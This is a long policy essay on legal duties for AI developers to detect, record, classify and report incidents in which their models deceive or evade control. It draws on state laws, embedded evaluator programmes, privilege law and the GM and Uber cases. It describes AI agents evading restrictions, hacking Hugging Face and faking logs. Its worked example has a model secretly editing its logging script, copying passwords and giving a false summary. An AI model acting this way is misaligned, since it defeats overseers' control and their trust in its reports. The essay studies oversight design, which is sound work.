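An earlier, stronger bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required developers to produce and publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days. A developer that had done no assessment would have violated it, whereas under the act that Illinois adopted, that developer may have nothing to send.

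### Reports at fixed intervals

The 90-day requirement also differs from the common practice of reporting on a model when it is released. Release is convenient because developers already test their models and publish documentation then, but it is also when they are in the greatest hurry. If a company must complete a risk assessment before it can launch a model, its staff will be under pressure to finish it on time, even if that means doing it badly.

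Release is also too late to start looking for the misbehavior that the deception clause addresses. Developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught that attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research works as an outside evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

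Requiring an assessment before each internal use would catch problems sooner but would make assessments even more rushed. Developers change their internal models constantly, so it would be hard to define when a new version needed a new assessment. Quarterly reports would avoid both problems, because they would cover every model the company used that quarter and staff could plan the work. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has also argued that periodic reporting saves time and avoids rushed assessments before release.

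METR has already tried something similar with several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The review covered a fixed month, so its timing did not depend on any company's release schedule. But participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

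Fixed reporting intervals also let the state infer more when a company files nothing. If companies must report only when they discover misbehavior, one that files nothing may have found nothing or may not have looked. If every company must report quarterly on what it searched and how thoroughly, a company that did not look has to admit it, miss the deadline or lie. Economists expect companies to face pressure to test when buyers know that everyone could have tested, and regular reporting partly restores that pressure.

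Quarterly reporting could delay a serious finding by almost three months if it came on the second day of a quarter, so it can supplement a duty to report incidents but cannot replace it. Quarterly reports also rely on results from earlier models as evidence about later ones, which works only if models improve gradually and the safeguards leave some margin. If AI research speeds up, three months may cover several generations of models, and reports would have to be more frequent. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when reporting an incident quickly would interfere with containing it, the law should require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over.

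### Outsiders who look

A developer cannot as easily avoid learning of misbehavior if outsiders are examining its systems. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The value of each arrangement depends largely on who decides what the outsiders may examine and who controls what they publish.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now work at the company with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to redact sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent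 chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under this kind of access, showed how much a right to redact can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

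They could not check it, however. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The redactions concerned commercial secrets, not misbehavior. But a detailed account of how a model deceived its developer would often reveal how the company trains and monitors its models, so it could be redacted too.

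OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look at training, tests and internal use, which covers most of the places where reportable deception could appear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

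Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should at least learn what it could not examine.

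If reporting findings became burdensome, either company could also agree to a narrower scope next time or let the arrangement lapse. Its evaluators would know this while they worked. A legal duty to admit outsiders would remove that option, and Illinois has come closest to enacting one.

Under the Illinois act, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can, however, restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

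| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who publishes | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR | Sensitive information |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Each assessor | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The statute | The developer | Trade secrets and security-related information |

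The Illinois act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and whether its internal controls are adequate. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported every one. Yet a federal law can substitute for the Illinois act only if it also requires outside audits of incident reporting. A state that copies the Illinois audit should extend it to the incident section.

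The auditor also depends on the developer to publish the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act lets officials request access to the report, but again with redactions. It gives auditors no express right to say publicly that the redactions go too far, so their position is weaker than METR's at Anthropic.

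The most useful combination would have a statute set the scope, as in Illinois, and include a right to publish like the one in METR's agreement. The law should also treat a developer as knowing whatever an auditor or evaluator has told its staff. Otherwise the developer could argue that an outsider had made the discovery.

### Cost, empty tests and aging standards

Developers can object that running the monitor is expensive, since the cost grows with the amount of text their models produce. A legislature could reduce that cost by allowing lighter monitoring of low-risk work, such as summarizing documents with a model that has no access to other systems. Reading the flags could cost far less. If one employee who costs $300,000 a year could read every flag in the earlier example, the expense would be 0.06 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the smallest that counts as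 a large frontier developer.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. One organization, METR, is involved at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the review of four companies. California's legislators recognized the problem while drafting SB 53. A State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill that delayed yearly outside audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. California and New York both dropped the audits from their final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois left about a year and a half between signing its act and the first audits. If too few competent auditors exist by 2028, developers may hire people who can check paperwork but cannot tell whether a monitor works.

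Requiring developers to look for misbehavior would encourage tests done only to comply. A developer that must search its logs can choose a search that finds almost nothing, as in the earlier example of the token search. Such a search could still satisfy a rule that counts hours spent or transcripts scanned, since a useless monitor can scan every transcript.

A better check is to measure what the search finds. An auditor could plant 20 transcripts containing known misbehavior among the real ones and see how many the developer catches. In the earlier calculation, the real search found half of what existed and the token search found one case in twenty. Even this small test would distinguish the two searches. With a pass mark of five, the real search would fail about once in 170 audits, and the token search would pass about once in 400. However, the test measures only how well the developer detects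 kinds of misbehavior that the auditor has thought of.

Standards can also go out of date. A rule written in 2026 might require developers to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This monitoring would be of little use if later models stopped revealing their plans there. One question Apollo Research is studying at OpenAI is whether such reasoning would be detectable. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* about the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. They advise governments to build in ways to update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measure itself.

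California currently leaves each developer to revise its own framework at least once a year. This keeps the methods up to date but lets the developer decide how demanding they are. A statute could instead set the purpose of the search and the share of planted cases that a developer must catch, and let an agency change the methods and the interval by regulation. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow rulemaking powers of this kind for incident reporting. The agency would need staff who understand the technology well enough to tell when a test has stopped working, and it would compete for them with the companies it regulates.

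## Getting findings written down

A developer can run every search the law requires and still leave no written record for an auditor or court to review. For example, an engineer who notices a gap in a model's activity log can explain it to her manager in person, and they can fix the problem without writing anything down. Lawyers sometimes advise even honest companies to work this way.

### Why companies avoid written findings

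In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including emails, chat messages and drafts. Lawyers call this process litigation discovery, which is different from a developer's discovery of misbehavior in its model.

Suppose the engineer writes to her manager, "The model hid from us while it copied the passwords." If a thief later uses those passwords to steal customers' data, the customers' lawyers can obtain the message and read it to a jury as proof of what the company knew. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as a precedent for companies losing in court because of their internal communications. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in that case in 1981, and the evidence included Ford's own crash tests.

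The message also shows when the company learned enough to start the reporting deadline, which a conversation in the corridor does not.

In the earlier calculation, a developer that stood to lose $50 million if exposed did better to report a finding, because hiding it cost $10 million on average and reporting it cost $6 million. If leaving no written record cuts the chance of exposure from 20 to 5 percent, hiding the finding costs only $2.5 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet.

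Companies can withhold some documents from discovery in litigation. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to a technical consultant the lawyer hires to help. A separate rule protects "work product", material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If the engineer analyzed the gap at a lawyer's request, the company might be able to withhold her analysis, but it could not withhold the activity log on the same grounds.

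Companies cannot be sure that privilege will keep an investigation report confidential. In 2019, a thief stole the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after the bank discovered the theft, it hired a law firm, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, but in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing. The bank had failed to show that the report would have been any different without the threat of a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with technical and management staff, and it had a contract with Mandiant before the theft.

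### What lawyers do after a data breach

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence on how companies respond to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to.

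One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. A lawyer said the share of their cases that produced a written report had fallen from about three-quarters before the Capital One ruling to a quarter or less.

When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to state that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. If an investigator recommended nine repairs and the company made three, the victims of a later attack could point to the six it had not made.

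These practices make it harder to learn from a breach. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies without a report could not check a year later whether they had fixed the problems. Staff who had heard the findings might have left, and some advice is too detailed to give aloud, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow. Technical staff also lost a document they could have used to ask for a bigger budget. Lawyers who passed on the advice often got it wrong or left parts out.

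The reports that companies did commission were misleading as a group, because lawyers were more willing to document a breach when the company had good security than when its security was terrible. Insurers therefore had little data on which precautions worked. One underwriter, lacking real data, relied on personal understanding to overhaul their company's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020. Regulators were less affected. One said that companies mostly no longer wrote reports, but that a summary and a call with technical staff were usually enough to establish whether a company had broken the law.

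The researchers caution that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They took notes instead of recording the interviews because recording made people uncomfortable. They also suspect that lawyers exaggerate the danger. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and law firms that specialize in breaches have a commercial interest in persuading clients that only a lawyer can keep an investigation confidential. A company may therefore suppress a record that would probably have done it little harm.

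The effect was much weaker before a breach. Privilege rarely covers routine security audits, yet most interviewees thought companies carried them out anyway, because preventing an attack was worth the legal risk. But some lawyers softened alarming audits, and one told a security firm to leave a damaging assessment in draft.

For an AI developer, routine monitoring resembles those audits, while investigating the four-minute gap resembles responding to a breach. If the parallel holds, developers will keep their monitors running, and the document they are most likely to leave unwritten is the explanation of what a model did. They will probably fear lawsuits less when a model's deception has harmed nobody, since there is no obvious plaintiff, but they will still have to worry about the reporting deadline.

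### What changes when the law requires a record

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that outside scrutiny of documents can make developers more careful. It proposes 15 rules for AI developers and governments, nine of which require documentation of matters such as risk assessments, security and shutdown procedures. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A developer that must keep records, and expects a judge to compare them with better ones, has a reason to do work that compares well. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the paper reviewed gave courts the power to make this comparison, so nobody had yet tested the prediction on AI developers.

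Both works predict that companies will write fewer voluntary records when outsiders can use the documents against them. *Pitfalls* quotes published legal advice in which an engineer's helpful email about a design flaw later implicates the company.

Both proposals would require companies to disclose facts, but Schwarcz and colleagues would protect a company's own analysis of what went wrong. *Pitfalls* would make developers document their risks and leave the documents open to scrutiny. Schwarcz and colleagues would create a new privilege for a company's response to a breach, so that investigators could write frankly and share their reports with insurers and regulators. To keep companies accountable, they would separately require disclosure of specific evidence, perhaps through software that preserves it automatically.

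Credit card breaches offer a partial test. The card industry's rules require a certified investigator to examine a breach and send the findings to the industry's standards council. This produces a record even though lawyers discourage reports elsewhere. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that the people suing it could obtain the records of this investigation, but it ran a second investigation under its lawyers and successfully claimed privilege for that one. A requirement can therefore guarantee a basic record while the franker discussion moves into a privileged investigation. None of the lawyers interviewed ran double investigations, mainly because of the cost.

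A duty to record findings can also backfire if the developer is free not to look for misbehavior. Like the larger penalty for concealment in the earlier calculation, it can make hiding a finding worse for the developer than reporting it, and a developer that foresees this does not look. *Pitfalls* avoids this problem by requiring risk assessments as well as records. A state that requires records should likewise require a minimum level of testing.

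### Complaints and bugs instead of incidents

AI companies already collect much of the relevant information under other names. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) draws on his experience running the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. He had hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, but after eight years few do. He blames product liability, because any harm a company catalogs could lead to a lawsuit. Many companies instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model.

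McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but if the engineer's case became a ticket reading "block models from editing the logging script", the state would have no record of why the fix was needed. A record-keeping rule should therefore cover complaints, bug reports and monitor alerts, whatever the company calls them.

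### What a record-keeping rule has to settle

Current state laws require little record-keeping. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California act, contains only one retention rule in its sections on safety frameworks and incident reports, covering information that a developer has redacted from its published documents. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The 2026 amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, replaces that version. The law firm Davis Polk's summary of the final law lists a retention rule like California's and no duty to record tests.

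| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| New York, first version | Safety tests and their results, in repeatable detail | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| New York, final version | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring | Logs that the system generates automatically | At least 6 months |

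The first version of New York's rule would not have covered the four-minute gap, because the engineer noticed it during ordinary work and not in a safety test. A better rule would require developers to keep activity logs from internal use, training runs and tests, along with monitor alerts and records of what staff did about them. It should cover customers' conversations more narrowly because they contain private information. A state might require developers to keep only those that a monitor or a person has flagged.

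The rule should also require developers to keep a copy of their models' logs that the models cannot alter, so that the evidence survives if a model falsifies or destroys the original. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face attack.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs if a problem surfaces only when someone uses a stolen password. Even five years would have been too short for DuPont, which had held some of its information on PFOA for more than two decades when the US Environmental Protection Agency acted. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A million one-megabyte transcripts a month would come to 60 terabytes after five years, which would cost $1,500 a month to store at an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month. Privacy and security are better reasons for a limit, since old logs can contain passwords and trade secrets.

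Developers should record what they searched and how, even when they find nothing. Otherwise the state cannot distinguish a developer with well-behaved models from one that never looked. The records also let an honest developer show that it searched properly and missed something difficult to find.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but that alone does not stop someone who sues a developer from demanding the developer's own copy. A state could let its regulator and independent auditors inspect all of a developer's written findings, and let courts decide what the parties to a lawsuit may see.

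If the state also wants to protect frank analysis, the privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues propose needs to change. Their privilege begins with a breach, which is a fairly clear event. Misbehavior inside a developer's own systems often has no such starting point, so a developer could keep all its monitoring confidential by describing it as a response to some incident. The state could protect the analysis only after the developer has filed a factual record of the event.

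**What a court may infer from a missing record.** Federal courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. They may presume the evidence was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. This rule does not apply if nobody wrote the record. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge would see a missing report as "a transparent effort to hide information", but that is an opinion about how judges might react, so a company cannot rely on it or be held to it.

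A statute could explicitly let a court presume that a missing record would have shown a reportable event, unless the developer proves that it lost the record by accident despite reasonable precautions. The penalty would then match what the developer stood to gain by losing the record. A small fixed fine would be a poor choice, because the developer could find it cheaper to pay than to report.

### A record that leaves the law to someone else

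Engineers may hesitate to write anything if they think that they must first decide whether a model has committed a "critical safety incident". California's report form adds to this pressure because it asks why the event qualifies, which is a legal conclusion. But the engineer does not have to supply that conclusion. She could file this record on the day she finds the gap:

| Question | Engineer's entry |
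|---|---|
| When did it happen? | April 6, 2027, from 02:14 to 02:18 |
| Who noticed it, and when? | I did, at 10:40 the same day, while checking an unrelated error |
| What was the model doing? | Routine coding for the company, not a test designed to elicit deception |
| What did you observe? | The activity log has no entries for four minutes. The backup shows that the model's account changed the logging script at 02:14 and restored it at 02:18. Two security passwords are in the model's working folder. |
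| What did the model report? | Its daily summary stated that it had not changed the logging script |
| What don't you know? | Whether anyone has used the passwords, and whether another program was using the model's account |
| What have you saved? | The log, both versions of the script, the summary and the full transcript |
| What have you done? | Replaced both passwords at 11:05 and paused the model |

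The engineer does not have to guess at the model's motives or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Writing "the model deceived us" would go beyond her evidence, since another program might have used the account, and so would writing "logging bug", the explanation that suits the company. The entry about the test matters because the deception clause exempts tests designed to elicit the behavior, and she can answer it from what she knows about the task.

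Like the bare, factual style that breach lawyers prefer, this format would give an opposing lawyer fewer dramatic phrases to quote. But its questions are compulsory, so a lawyer who wanted to remove the passwords from the record, as the breach lawyers wanted to remove the vulnerable server, would have to leave a required answer incomplete. The system should save the original entry and show any later changes alongside it.

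Someone with legal training would then decide whether the event is reportable and record the reasons separately, even if the answer is no. Under the reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois, the 72 hours could start at 10:40 on April 6, but in California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers classified it. A drafter can prevent that argument by starting the deadline when the engineer files her record.

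## Stopping findings from being relabeled

Once the engineer has filed her record, someone at the company has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. The deception clause applies only if several conditions all hold, so a lawyer who would rather not report needs a good argument against only one of them. Suppose an honest lawyer sees a 70 percent chance that the model used deceptive techniques, a 70 percent chance that the exception for evaluations does not apply, and a 40 percent chance that the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three conditions hold is just under 20 percent.

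### Three conditions, each with two readings

Arnold and Llerena went through the clause in July 2026, using what was then public about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They found room for doubt about every condition.

California's act does not define "deceptive techniques". On a broad reading, the agents used them, because they got around OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On a narrow reading, they used every available means to complete the task and misled nobody. In July, it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's late-August finding, reported by Mission Local, that they had faked some of their logs makes the narrow reading much harder to defend. But a lawyer could still argue that the clause does not apply, because it covers only deception used "to subvert" the developer's controls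 or monitoring. A model might delete a log to free up disk space or to avoid notice, and the developer may not be able to tell which.

The phrase "designed to elicit this behavior" limits the exception for evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read "this behavior" as the deception itself. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, so on their reading the exception arguably does not apply. KQED, however, reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could defend KQED's reading by arguing that OpenAI had asked its models to break through computer defenses, and that breaking through OpenAI's own was the same behavior. But then a developer could excuse more misbehavior by running more dangerous tests. The developer could also describe the purpose of every test as "observing unexpected behavior", which would exempt almost anything.

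Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to satisfy. The case for reporting is that the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which weighs against reporting because the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk a little.

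The act also does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Suppose a developer estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and revised it to 1 in 5,000 after an incident. The estimate doubled but rose by only 0.01 percentage points, so whether the increase seems material depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms.

A company can adopt any of these narrow readings in good faith. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want much more reporting than the law requires, concluded that it arguably did not cover the attack. On August 10, a state official told legislators that, in the state's view, the attack fell below the threshold. OpenAI had already made the attack public by then, but METR had not yet published its finding about the faked logs. The official's conclusion shows that a developer with a similar case, and no victim to announce it, could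 stay silent and cite the state's interpretation. It is not evidence that OpenAI relabeled anything.

### General Motors and the word "defect"

Companies in other industries have gone further than choosing a convenient reading. American carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. The words "defect" and "safety-related" therefore have legal consequences, and General Motors (GM) trained engineers to avoid both.

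GM's training slides from January 2008 are attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled an investigation into why the company was slow to report faulty ignition switches. One slide lists dozens of "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. Engineers could do without some of them, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "serious", "defect" and "safety related". Another slide gives replacements, such as "issue", "condition" or "matter" for "problem", and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

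Some of GM's advice was sound. In its slides, GM preferred a report that windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for several minutes over one that called a fault "a lawsuit waiting to happen". The engineer's record of the four-minute gap follows the same principle. But her record goes to someone who must decide whether the legal term applies, while GM's engineers learned to avoid the legal term even when it was correct. Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that engineers needed such words to warn their superiors about a suspected problem.

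In GM cars with a defective ignition switch, a bumped or heavily loaded key could turn the ignition off while the car was moving, and the airbags might then fail to deploy. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. GM admitted that it reported the defect late and paid $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations.

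It is less clear that the word list caused the delay. Friedman said only that the training "could have compounded" GM's other failings. He also quoted a 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained, without using any word on the list, that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that the airbags would then not deploy. Investigators, lawyers and senior executives at GM knew about the defect, according to Friedman, but the company did not report it until February 2014. A plain factual record is therefore not enough unless someone has to classify it by a deadline.

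### Uber's "research" agreement

Uber relabeled an entire data breach. In October 2016, hackers used stolen login keys to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency about the company's data practices.

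Instead of telling the FTC, Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting software flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and did not mention that they had downloaded anything. Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

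A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. In May 2023, a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, *Current Month (March 2025)*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November (*United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the case on June 29, 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

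Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that authorization depends on whether the hackers had permission when they got in. He also argued that he had at least believed the agreement made the access legal. The court answered that an agreement really meant to legalize the access would have described the incident accurately, which made the false description evidence against him.

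A developer that relabels a finding may not face the same outcome as Sullivan. His convictions depended on a felony by human hackers and a federal investigation already under way, and there may be neither when a developer files a model's deception under "logging bugs". But a reporting statute can adopt the court's rule about timing. It should classify an event by what the model was allowed to do when it acted, so that a developer cannot give a model permission to edit its logs on Tuesday and then treat the edits it made on Monday as authorized.

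### Which designs miss incidents

Good-faith narrow readings and deliberate relabeling both depend on how a definition is designed. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined which designs are likely to miss incidents. They drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields to build a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten incidents, including state-sponsored hacking with an AI coding tool, mass production of sexualized fake images, and an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Using the flowchart, they escalated five incidents, marked two for an alert and discarded three.

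From this exercise and a reading of existing laws, they identified four designs that miss incidents:

- **Confirmed harm.** The developer may see a model help with a weapon, or see someone steal its weights, but not the harm that follows elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues find this design in the EU AI Act as well as in most of SB 53.
- **Incidents judged one at a time.** Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualized images an hour at the peak. Each might rate as moderate harm, but together they were severe.
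- **Thresholds that are hard to test or set very high.** A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has breached a law protecting fundamental rights. SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds are clear but very high.
- **Single events only.** Some harms, such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, continue at a low level with no obvious beginning or end.

Judging incidents separately also makes it easier for a developer to relabel findings. If a model edits its logs on 12 nights, the company can close 12 small tickets and never consider the pattern. EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, and a statute on AI incidents could require the same of AI developers.

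Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because people making an early decision can rarely determine it and do not need to. International health rules similarly apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The flowchart from Gomez and colleagues calls for immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a model, even without confirmed harm. They wrote it before the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably have covered that attack without anyone having to prove deception.

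The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covers just ten incidents, which the researchers chose and judged themselves. They report that the fake images and the psychological harm to chatbot users reached the severity needed for escalation once grouped, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category on the quantified scale. Another team might have scored both differently. The researchers also did not observe how developers classify their own findings, so the study can show gaps in a definition but not how often companies use them.

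### Defining the event by what the model did

The most direct remedy is to replace "deceptive techniques" with a list of actions that an engineer can observe. A statute could require a notice whenever a frontier model, without permission given in advance:

- changes, disables or avoids a log, monitor or access control
- obtains or uses a password or access that nobody gave it
- acts outside the computing environment assigned to it
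- gives a false account of doing any of these things

The engineer's case meets three of these descriptions, because of the changed script, the copied passwords and the false summary. Under the current clause, the company could argue that the summary was an ordinary error, that replacing the passwords within 25 minutes had removed any catastrophic risk, and that the matter was a "logging issue". Under the list, none of these arguments would affect the duty to send a notice. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control trigger a report but would not require either.

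A list will miss forms of misbehavior that nobody thought of, so it should add to the deception clause instead of replacing it. It will also include harmless events, such as a model adjusting a log setting while fixing a bug. A developer could also exploit the word "permission" by authorizing its models to change anything, so the statute should require specific written permission for access to monitoring systems. To use the exception for evaluations, a developer should have to record, before a test starts, what behavior it is meant to elicit. The exception should not cover anything the model does outside the test environment.

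### Short notices for doubtful cases

A wider definition would discourage developers from looking for misbehavior if every event led to a full report costing the $6 million assumed earlier. A definition covering only one finding in ten kept the search worthwhile but left a 1 percent chance of an early report.

Short notices can avoid most of that tradeoff. Suppose the developer sends a notice costing $50,000 for every finding, and the state asks for a full report on one in ten. The average reporting cost is then $650,000, and the gain from looking is $435,000. The developer still looks, and the chance that the state hears about a dangerous behavior early rises to 10 percent. The average is also below the $1 million cost of hiding a finding in the earlier example. But a developer that could predict which findings would require a $6 million full report would still be tempted to hide them, so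 the penalty for concealment remains necessary.

GM's settlement offers a precedent. For a year, the company had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety-related issue under consideration, with a description and the vehicles affected. GM did not have to decide first whether an issue was a defect. An AI developer's notice could be as simple. The engineer's company could summarize her record in two or three sentences and state that nobody yet knew whether another program had used the model's account. Unlike California's form, the notice form should not ask why the event qualifies, and the law should state that a company admits nothing by sending a notice.

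The state would receive many notices, and a developer could bury an alarming one among hundreds of dull ones. Gomez and colleagues' proposal for continuing harms may help with frequent minor events. Developers would track how often such events happen and report an abnormal rise. If a company's models normally change log settings without permission 40 times a month, a jump to 120 would require a notice even if no single change looked serious. The state would have to define the categories, because otherwise each developer would choose its own baseline. Copying security passwords should always require a separate notice.

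### Reasons and reviewers

When a developer decides that an event does not need a full report, it should record which condition was not met, what evidence supports that conclusion and what new fact would change it. In the engineer's case, the company might write that the event was not deception because another program was probably using the model's account. If the access records later rule out another program, the company has to reconsider. An inspector can also compare decisions, and ask a company to explain why it blamed much the same behavior on another program in April, a logging bug in May and a quirk of training in June.

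These records take time to write, and companies may fill them with stock phrases. They can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which already leads some companies to avoid written reports. A short form with required answers would limit the work, and a few inspections a year would make stock phrases riskier.

The person who decides how to classify a finding should not be responsible for the product or for the failure. The manager of the coding model may have a launch date to meet. At Uber, Sullivan was in charge of the security that had failed, helped draft the agreement that relabeled the failure, and did not tell the company's general counsel. OpenAI already sends suspected cases to its safety and alignment teams. A reviewer should receive the engineer's original record, because a manager may have relabeled the finding when summarizing it.

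Outside reviewers understand the system less well, and internal ones still work for the company. A company can also use review to delay reporting. Friedman describes a GM committee that met about the ignition switch on December 17, 2013, did not agree to report it, and did not meet again until January 31. The later settlement barred GM from using the lack of a precise cause or a remedy as a reason to postpone recall decisions. An AI statute should likewise keep the deadline running during review. If the deadline arrives before the reviewer has decided, the company should send the notice anyway.

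### Letting an agency revise the definition

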